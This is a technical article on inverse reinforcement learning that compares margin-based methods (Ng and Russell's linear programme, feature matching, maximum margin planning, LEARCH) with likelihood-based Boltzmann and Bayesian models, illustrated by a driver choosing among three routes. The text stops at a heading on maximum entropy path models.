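# Maximum-likelihood and margin-based reward learning in inverse reinforcement learning

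## Background: inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent acts on from records of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial one. Few good drivers could state how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid an awkward junction, but IRL can be used to infer that trade-off from how they drive.

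A simpler approach, behaviour cloning, skips the reward and trains a model to map each situation directly to the expert's action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn at a particular intersection, but it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through those too. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general argument that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as before. The survey's examples of IRL in use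 include predicting taxi routes and performing helicopter manoeuvres, for which the learner weighed 24 features of an expert pilot's flying.

### Decision processes, policies and values

Most work on IRL models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, receives $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$, whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. In an IRL problem, every part of the MDP is given except the reward function $r$.

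A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that the expert produced, and the data for IRL are a set $\mathcal{D} = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}$ of them.

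The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ a future reward counts as much as an immediate one. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

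$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed, so the agent takes $a$ once and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its action values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

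$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

which sets the worth of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. Anyone who has $Q^*$ can behave optimally without further planning, by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A learner cannot search over every conceivable reward function, so it restricts the search to a family $r_\theta$ and looks for the reward parameters $\theta$. The commonest family is linear. The modeller picks features $\phi(s,a)$, which are measurable properties of a state and action such as the time a stretch of road takes, and the parameters are one weight per feature:

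$$r_w(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d\,\phi_d(s,a).$$

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For the expert, whose policy the learner does not have, an average over the demonstrations stands in:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

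Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return under any weights, including the expert's true ones. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and $\mu(\pi)$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations, the expected returns of the policy and the expert differ by at most $\epsilon$.

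Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that uses this. They show that the policy it returns performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

### A driver with three routes

A driver travels regularly from A to B by one of three routes. Each route has two features, the time it takes and the number of turns. The reward for a route is minus the weighted total of the two, $-(w_1 \times \text{time} + w_2 \times \text{turns})$, so a positive weight means the driver dislikes the feature. The weights may take either sign, and a negative $w_2$ would describe a driver who enjoys turning. The demonstrations are ten recorded trips.

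| Route | Time | Turns | Reward | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | $-3w_1$ | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $-(2w_1 + w_2)$ | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | $-(4w_1 + 2w_2)$ | 1 |

In this small MDP, the driver makes one decision, at A, and each trajectory is a whole route, so discounting doesn't matter and a policy is three probabilities. Over the ten trips, the average feature values are 2.8 for time and 0.5 for turns. The single trip on route 3 is hard to explain, because route 3 takes twice as long as route 2 and has twice as many turns. A driver who dislikes both would not choose it over route 2.

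### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The obvious way to state the IRL problem is to ask for a reward under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal. With a linear reward that means weights for which

$$w^\top \mu(\pi_E) \ge w^\top \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Setting every weight to zero satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero for any policy. All behaviour is therefore optimal, including the expert's. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) mention another degenerate answer, a flat reward, which is the same for every action in every state. IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution.

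Even after the degenerate answers are ruled out, different rewards can still explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the driver had taken route 1 on all ten trips. Weights of $(1, 2)$ give the three routes rewards of $-3$, $-4$ and $-8$, so route 1 is best. Weights of $(-1, 3)$ give $3$, $-1$ and $-2$, and route 1 is best again. The first pair describes someone in a hurry who also dislikes turning, and the second describes someone who likes being on the road and strongly dislikes turning. No number of further trips on route 1 could distinguish the two. But if a new road opened with a time of 5 and no turns, the first driver would stay on route 1 and the second would switch.

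Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer set aside differences between rewards that never change which policy is optimal. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies. Another is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a trajectory except at the two ends, so they give the agent no reason to act differently. Other differences matter because they change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached, as with the new road. More of the same evidence is not enough to remove the ambiguity, since, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

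In the actual record, the driver used each of the three routes at least once, so all ten trips can be optimal only if the three routes tie for best. Routes 1 and 2 tie only if $w_1 = w_2$, and routes 2 and 3 tie only if $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$. Only $(0, 0)$ meets both conditions, so requiring a perfect fit leaves the learner with weights under which every route is equally good, which carry no information about the driver's preferences.

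The same difficulty arises in inverse optimization, the branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, divide the field into classical models, which require every observed decision to be exactly optimal, and data-driven models, which instead use a loss that penalises departures from optimality. Because real records of behaviour are noisy and inconsistent, they usually call for a data-driven model. An IRL method for such records therefore needs a way to score rewards that fit imperfectly and a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well.

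### The nested loop

A reward does not by itself specify how an agent would behave, so checking a candidate reward against the demonstrations requires solving the MDP first. Most IRL algorithms therefore alternate between two steps, which Gammelli and colleagues set out in schematic form. The algorithm updates the reward parameters using the method's objective, then finds a policy that maximises return under the new reward. It compares the result with the demonstrations and repeats both steps until the parameters converge. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, describe this as a nested structure, with planning as the inner problem and the measure of fit as the outer one.

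The inner problem is itself iterative. A standard way to solve it, value iteration, starts from arbitrary values and applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

to every state, over and over, until the values stop changing. For the driver this amounts to comparing three numbers. With 10,000 states and four actions, the full transition table has 400 million entries, and in the worst case each sweep reads all of them. There may be hundreds of sweeps for each update of the reward, and hundreds of updates. Most real transition tables consist largely of zeros, which helps a good deal, but the multiplication remains. Zeng and colleagues judge the burden manageable when the states fit in a table and significant in high-dimensional problems, where the values themselves need approximating.

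### Origins

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an inverse problem of optimal control, which was to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic loss. Economists reached a similar problem when estimating dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who consider the future as they make a series of choices. As Zeng and colleagues recount, Rust in 1987 put a dynamic programming problem inside a likelihood maximisation and solved the inner problem again for each parameter update, which is the same nested loop. In 1993 Hotz and Miller proposed avoiding the repeated solving by first estimating the choice probabilities from the data, then fitting the parameters to them. In operations research, Burton and Toint were estimating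 the costs of road-like links from observed shortest paths by 1992, a task similar to the driver's.

Work on this problem in artificial intelligence began with *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). The later paper characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. It gives three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the expert's entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell treated degeneracy as a key issue in all three cases. They addressed it with a heuristic, choosing among the rewards that fit one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This makes the search a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

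Researchers later developed two main ways to address the ambiguity. Margin-based methods look for a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than each alternative by a set amount. Maximum margin planning turned this idea into a general method. Likelihood-based methods, best known through the maximum entropy model, treat the demonstrations as random draws from a model of the expert and choose the reward parameters that make those draws most probable.

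## The margin-based position: the expert should beat every alternative

The margin-based position grew out of a practical problem in robotics. A mobile robot usually has a perception system, which turns sensor readings into terrain features, and a planner, which finds the lowest-cost path across a cost map. Engineers tuned the conversion from features to costs by hand, adjusting many parameters and watching how the robot drove. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed learning the conversion from example paths.

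The main argument for the margin is that it assumes little. The learner needs a planner, which it can treat as a black box, but it doesn't need a theory of how often or why the expert errs. Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether a true reward exists. It aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour and uses the MDP to tie separate decisions together into a plan. They compare this to discriminative learning, which models only the output wanted for each input, while generative learning models how the data arose. Human experts rarely maximise a reward in the learner's own MDP, so on this argument a method that doesn't assume they do is safer.

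The margin can also vary between alternatives. A path one cell to the side of the expert's is almost as good, while a path through a building is not. If the margin grows with the size of the deviation, the learner must score the path through the building far below the expert's, but can score the neighbouring path only slightly below it.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The linear programme in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* applies the idea one state at a time. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a vector $r$ with one entry per state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The expert's values are then $(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r$. The expert's policy is optimal when its action leads, in every state, to at least as much expected value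 as any other action would:

$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in $r$, and a flat reward satisfies all of them. To choose among the rewards that remain, the programme adds up, over all states, the gap between the expert's action and the best other action. It maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi_E(s)} \Big[(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r\Big]_s - \kappa \sum_s |r(s)|$$

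subject to the inequalities and to a bound on the size of each $r(s)$. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double the gap and the programme would have no solution. The penalty, with its weight $\kappa$, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revive the programme and implement it in about thirty lines of code for a standard solver. They derive the critical value of $\kappa$ above which the zero reward is optimal, and suggest setting $\kappa$ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. Because the programme is convex, the solver finds a global optimum rather than a local one. This matters for their intended applications in psychology and neuroscience, where later analyses may depend on the fitted reward. Solving a grid of 256 states took 1.65 seconds.

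The inequalities require the expert to act optimally in every state under one reward. If an animal pursues several conflicting goals in turn, zero reward is often the only solution. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, with constraints only on the states visited. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a softer version in which the expert's action should beat each alternative by 1, but shortfalls are allowed in any state and penalised.

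### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng moved the comparison from single actions to whole policies. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one, $\pi_0$. In each round it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin $t$:

$$\max_{t,\ \|w\| \le 1} t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top \hat\mu \ge w^\top \mu(\pi_j) + t \ \text{ for every } \pi_j \text{ on the list}.$$

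The algorithm then plans with those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats, stopping when $t$ falls to a tolerance $\epsilon$. Finding the weights is the same calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two classes of points with the widest possible gap. The expert's feature expectations form one class and those of the listed policies form the other. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic programming solver. It tracks a point that moves towards $\hat\mu$ as the list grows, and uses the difference between $\hat\mu$ and that point as the weights.

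When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert under the true weights, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. A person can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can choose one at random at the start of each trajectory, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

Once all three routes are on the list, mixing them in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly reproduces the driver's feature averages of 2.8 and 0.5. A mixture cannot score higher than every route in it, so the largest margin is zero, and setting all the reward weights to zero attains it. Gammelli and colleagues warn that the weights and margin also collapse to zero whenever the expert is suboptimal.

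In 2007 Syed and Schapire recast the problem as a game between a player who picks the policy and an opponent who picks the weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w} \Big[w^\top \mu(\pi) - w^\top \hat\mu\Big], \qquad w \ge 0,\ \ w_1 + \dots + w_d = 1.$$

Because the weights must be non-negative, the modeller must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning) algorithm plans with the current weights, shrinks the weight on any feature where the learner is doing well compared with the expert, and plans again. The resulting policy performs well compared with the expert even under the least favourable weights.

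If more time and more turns both make a route worse, the solution for the driver is to take route 1 with probability 0.65 and route 2 with probability 0.35. This policy averages 2.65 in time and 0.35 in turns. Each figure is 0.15 below the driver's own, so the policy beats the driver by 0.15 whatever the weights are. It never takes route 3, which is worse than route 2 on both features. The improvement depends on the assumption about signs, which rules out a driver who enjoys the extra turns.

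MWAL is usually discussed alongside the margin methods, but it isn't strictly one, because its game doesn't require the expert to beat the alternatives. It matches or improves on the expert's features. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it outputs a mixture of policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire later showed, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, how to obtain a single stationary policy instead, which is simpler to describe and earns the same expected reward.

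### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues returned to the requirement that the expert should beat every alternative, and made the required margin depend on the alternative. Their training data consist of $n$ demonstrations, each with its own MDP. In practice, the MDPs are different maps with different starts and goals, and one weight vector has to work for all of them. The learner can then apply the weights to a map that no expert has seen.

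The method represents a plan by its visit counts $\rho$, where $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the plan takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let the matrix $F_i$ hold the features of every state-action pair on map $i$. The plan's feature expectations are then $F_i\rho$, and its expected return is $w^\top F_i \rho$. The visit counts of demonstration $i$ are $\rho_i$, and $\mathcal{G}_i$ is the set of all visit counts possible on its map.

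The modeller also chooses a loss $l_i(s,a) \ge 0$ for each state-action pair, which measures how bad it is to be there instead of following the demonstration. The simplest choice is 0 along the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere else, so that $l_i^\top \rho$ counts the steps a plan takes off the path. Ratliff and colleagues had somewhat better results with a smoothed version, in which cells near the path also have a low loss. The requirement on the weights is

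$$w^\top F_i \rho_i \ \ge\ w^\top F_i \rho + l_i^\top \rho \quad \text{for every } \rho \in \mathcal{G}_i.$$

There are too many plans to check one at a time, but if the inequality holds for the plan with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. Finding that plan is an ordinary planning problem in which the reward is $w^\top F_i + l_i^\top$, so the same planner can solve it. This step is called loss-augmented planning.

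**The quadratic programme.** There may also be no weights that satisfy every requirement, so each demonstration has a slack variable $\zeta_i$, the amount by which it may fall short:

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i\,\zeta_i^{\,q} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top F_i\rho_i + \zeta_i \ \ge\ \max_{\rho \in \mathcal{G}_i}\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho .$$

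Here $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. The constants $\beta_i$ stop long demonstrations from dominating short ones, and $q$ is 1 or 2, for a linear or a squared penalty. The programme also has to keep the weights small, because otherwise multiplying them by a large number could turn the slightest lead into one of any size. For a similar reason, the choice of 1 as the basic margin is arbitrary. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that, in the version without slack, the margin and the weights can grow together without changing the solution.

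The maximum in the constraint has a useful equivalent. Suppose a set of values $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ \ge\ (w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)_{s,a} + \sum_{s'} P_i(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with any discounting absorbed into $P_i$. Then no plan can earn more than $v$ from any state under the augmented reward, and the smallest such $v$ is exactly what the best plan earns. Putting these inequalities in place of the maximum gives a programme whose constraints grow only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations. A standard solver can handle it on small maps. It is still at least as hard as solving one of the MDPs by linear programming, which is slow compared with a specialised planner such as A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

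**The structured hinge loss.** At the solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as it needs to be. The constraints can therefore move into the objective, which for $q = 1$ and $\beta_i = 1$ becomes

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\max_{\rho \in \mathcal{G}_i}\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho \;-\; w^\top F_i \rho_i\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{C}.$$

The bracketed term is the structured hinge loss. It raises each plan's score by a margin equal to the plan's difference from the demonstration, takes the highest result, and subtracts the demonstration's score. It is never negative, because the demonstration is one of the plans and its margin is zero. It is zero only when the demonstration outscores every other plan by at least that plan's margin. With only two plans, it reduces to the hinge loss of an ordinary support vector machine.

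Making this quantity small also limits how far the learned behaviour can stray. Let $\hat\rho$ be the best plan under the learned weights, without augmentation. It scores at least as high as the demonstration, so

$$l_i^\top\hat\rho \ \le\ l_i^\top\hat\rho + w^\top F_i\hat\rho - w^\top F_i\rho_i \ \le\ \max_{\rho \in \mathcal{G}_i}\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho - w^\top F_i\rho_i .$$

The loss of the plan that the robot will actually follow is therefore never more than the hinge loss.

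**The subgradient step.** The objective is convex, but it has corners wherever two plans tie for best, and at a corner it has no gradient. A subgradient, the slope of any line or plane that touches the function at that point and stays below it everywhere else, does the same job. If $\rho_i^*$ is the best loss-augmented plan for demonstration $i$, a subgradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\,(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \lambda w .$$

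In each round, the algorithm runs the planner on the augmented reward for every map and counts the visits in each resulting plan. It subtracts the demonstration's visit counts, converts the difference into features with $F_i$ and moves the weights a short distance along $-g$. This raises the reward for features that are more common in the demonstration than in the plan, and lowers it for features that are more common in the plan. If the feature counts match, only the term $\lambda w$ remains, which shrinks the weights slightly. The step doesn't require a derivative of the planner. A* requires positive costs, so after each step the algorithm can reset any weight that breaks this condition to zero.

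The augmentation deliberately makes training harder by adding reward to places the expert did not go, so the expert's path has to outscore alternatives that receive a bonus. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this a handicap in *Learning to Search*. Weights that can reproduce the expert's path with the handicap should do so by a wider margin when it is removed after training.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on satellite images, training it twice on the same region, once with an example path that followed the road and once with one that stayed hidden among the trees. On a region outside the training data, the planner followed roads with the first set of weights and kept to the trees with the second. The demonstration is only qualitative, but it shows that a single example path can be enough to teach the planner which terrain to prefer. Engineers can also add prior knowledge, for instance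 by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

### The margin solution for the driver

For the ten recorded trips, let the loss be 1 for any route other than the one taken, the penalty on slack be linear, and the regularisation weight $\lambda$ be close to zero. Route 1 leads route 2 by $w_2 - w_1$ and route 3 by $w_1 + 2w_2$. The average hinge loss is smallest at weights of $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, where both leads are exactly 1.

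| Route taken | Trips | Reward | Best score with the margin added | Loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The average loss is $(6 \times 0 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2)/10 = 0.8$, compared with 1 at zero weights. A smaller lead for route 1 would increase the loss on the six trips that took it. A larger lead would not reduce the loss on those six trips, which already have their full margin, and would increase the loss on the other four. Every $\lambda$ up to 0.36 gives the same weights.

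The subgradient method approaches this answer indirectly. At zero weights, the alternatives tie in the augmented plans. If the planner breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered route, the augmented plans average 2.4 in time and 0.6 in turns, while the driver's trips average 2.8 and 0.5. The driver spends more time and turns less, so a step of size 1 moves the weights to $(-0.4, 0.1)$. This step is too large. Route 3 now has the highest reward, and the average loss rises from 1 to 1.31. A second step, of size ½, moves the weights to $(0.15, 0.75)$, and the loss falls to about 0.99. Temporary increases like this are normal for the method, which is why step size matters.

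In the solution, the negative weight on time describes a driver who likes being on the road and dislikes turning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six trips out of ten. Routes 2 and 3 receive the same reward, although the driver chose route 2 three times as often. The method treats the most frequent route as the winner and requires it to beat both others by the same margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ziebart and colleagues with the objection that experts often provide no clear winner.

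### Costs that are not linear in the features

A linear reward can express only what its features capture, and designing those features can be most of the work. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) extended maximum margin planning so that it builds some of its own features. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, first fits a linear reward in the usual way. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states on the demonstrated paths from states on the loss-augmented plans, adds the classifier's output as a new feature and fits the weights again. The new feature captures what the existing features missed. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that MMPBoost has no step for selecting among features.

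LEARCH (short for "learning to search") replaced MMPBoost as its developers' preferred method. It learns a cost function directly, in four steps:

1. Plan a path on each map using the current costs minus the loss.
2. Label the feature vectors along the planned path $+1$ and those along the demonstrated path $-1$.
3. Fit any regression model to the labels, such as a linear model or a neural network.
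4. Add a small multiple of the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost, and exponentiate to get the new cost.

The cost rises where only the planner went and falls where only the expert went. Exponentiating keeps every cost positive, as A* requires. To achieve this, MMPBoost had to run the whole linear algorithm inside its loop, which made it slower and harder to implement. LEARCH does not explicitly penalize the function's size and relies on early stopping to keep the function simple.

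Working with logarithms also lets costs range much more widely, because each learning step multiplies the cost instead of adding to it. This suits terrain, where the worst ground may need to cost hundreds of times as much as a road. *Learning to Search* illustrates this with a map whose only features were blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image. The best linear costs varied so little that the planner took the shortest path. LEARCH put the same features inside an exponential and reproduced the expert's style of route within six iterations.

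This log-linear version of LEARCH corrects another weakness of the original method. Penalising the length of $w$ favours features with wide numerical ranges. A feature that ranges ten times as widely as another can produce the same difference in cost with a tenth of the weight, so it tends to dominate. LEARCH removes this effect by rescaling each step according to how the features vary along the paths. Its developers used LEARCH algorithms to choose footsteps for a four-legged robot and to guide an off-road vehicle over hundreds of kilometres of natural terrain.

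### The augmented suboptimality loss

Inverse optimization arrived at the same loss by a different route. In its usual setting, an expert faces a situation $\hat s$, such as a day's list of customers, and picks a decision $\hat x$ from a feasible set $\mathbb{X}(\hat s)$. The learner looks for weights $\theta$ that make the decision cheap. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, define the augmented suboptimality loss as

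$$\ell_\theta(\hat s, \hat x) = \max_{x \in \mathbb{X}(\hat s)} \Big\{\theta^\top\big[\phi(\hat s,\hat x) - \phi(\hat s, x)\big] + d(\hat x, x)\Big\},$$

where $d$ is a distance between decisions. Without $d$, this is the older suboptimality loss, the amount by which the expert's decision costs more than the cheapest one. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) notes that all-zero weights bring the older loss to zero. For the driver's ten trips, no other weights do so. With a distance of 1 between different routes, zero weights have a loss of 1, and the minimum moves to the margin solution.

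Apart from using costs instead of rewards, this is the structured hinge loss. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that training with it is equivalent to maximum margin planning when the regulariser is the Euclidean norm, the distance counts mismatched components and the features are linear in the decision. They also extend it to decisions with continuous parts, such as quantities to ship, where the alternatives cannot all be listed. For these decisions, they use duality to turn the maximum into a finite set of constraints, much as maximum margin planning does with the values $v$.

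Their derivation gives a geometric reason for wanting a margin. When some weights explain all the data, those weights form a cone, and each face of the cone comes from comparing an observed decision with one of its alternatives. The incenter is the direction furthest, in angle, from the cone's boundary. Small errors in the data move the faces slightly, and they are less likely to rule out the incenter than any other choice. If the driver had taken route 1 on all ten trips, both $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 3)$ would explain the data. The incenter lies between them, at about $(-0.16, 0.99)$, and describes a driver who dislikes turning and hardly cares about time. The augmented suboptimality loss relaxes this idea for data that no weights can fully explain.

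Several recent papers build on this work:

- *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) uses the incenter to avoid ties. Weights that merely explain the data may leave several decisions equally good in a new situation, whereas the incenter gives a single prediction with high probability. The result assumes an expert who never errs.
- *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) has no human expert. It applies the loss to solutions of a difficult two-layer problem, learning a linear objective for the first layer that reproduces them without any knowledge of the second.
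- *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) pulls the learned costs towards a prior guess. With a deliberately poor expert, the learned policy outperformed the expert at every strength of the prior tested. The guess in that test was the true cost vector, though, which is as favourable as a prior can be.

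## The likelihood-based position: the expert's choices are draws from a probability model

The ten recorded trips come from a driver who does not always choose the same way. A margin-based method counts the four trips on routes 2 and 3 as shortfalls from the behaviour it tries to justify. Likelihood-based methods treat all ten trips as draws from a probability model of the driver, in which better routes are more probable but no route is impossible. The learner chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded trips most probable:

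$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\tau_i \mid \theta).$$

The main argument for this position is that every choice carries information. How often an expert picks an alternative indicates how much worse the expert finds it. Three trips on route 2 place it moderately below route 1. One trip on route 3 places it lower still, but shows that the driver sometimes finds it acceptable. A learner that demanded a perfect fit had to set all the weights to zero for this record, but a probability model can handle it. As Gleave and Toyer point out, such a model gives any set of demonstrations some probability, even when only a trivial reward would make them all optimal.

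The fitted model also assigns probabilities to routes instead of predicting only the best one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of predicting how likely a driver is to take a particular street. A car could use this probability to warn about traffic ahead without asking where the driver is going. Bayes' rule can combine the model's probabilities with those of other unknowns, such as the destination or which of several drivers made a trip.

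Unlike margin-based methods, likelihood-based methods require the modeller to specify how the expert's departures from the best choice arise. The main models differ in whether the expert chooses among single actions or whole paths, and in whether the expert's plans allow for later randomness.

### The Boltzmann action model

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), model each action separately. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its optimal action value:

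$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*_\theta(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and $1/\alpha$ is the temperature. An action whose value is higher than another's by 1 is 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as probable at a temperature of ½. As the temperature approaches zero, the expert always takes a best action, and as it grows without limit, the choice becomes uniformly random.

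Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise reward, and so is not exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. Given the reward, the choices are therefore independent, and the likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a trajectory is, but they are the same under every candidate reward, so they cancel when candidate rewards are compared.

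Ramachandran and Amir did not look for a single best reward, because they considered typical data too thin to support one. They combined the likelihood with a prior distribution over rewards and kept the whole posterior:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\,P(r).$$

A learner with a posterior over rewards can still choose how to act by solving a single planning problem. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread of the posterior to pick the starting state from which the next demonstration would be most informative. The same paper describes the Boltzmann model, introduced nearly twenty years earlier, as the standard one.

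The Bayesian version can give the same reward as a margin-based method. Ramachandran and Amir show that the most probable reward is the solution of Ng and Russell's linear programme when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the prior is Laplacian, which favours rewards close to zero.

Lopes and colleagues dropped the search over the whole posterior in 2009 and climbed the gradient of the likelihood instead. Ratia and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising

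$$\sum_{s} \mu_E(s) \sum_a \hat\pi_E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mu_E(s)$ is the share of the recorded decisions that the expert made in state $s$, and $\hat\pi_E$ gives the observed frequencies of the actions there. The method therefore matches the expert's actions state by state, with most weight on the states the expert visited most. Abbeel and Ng's method matches only the feature totals that those actions produce.

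In this model, the expert chooses noisily at every step, yet $Q^*$ values each action as if the expert would choose perfectly from then on. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as treating random choice as an optimisation error.

### The maximum entropy distribution over paths

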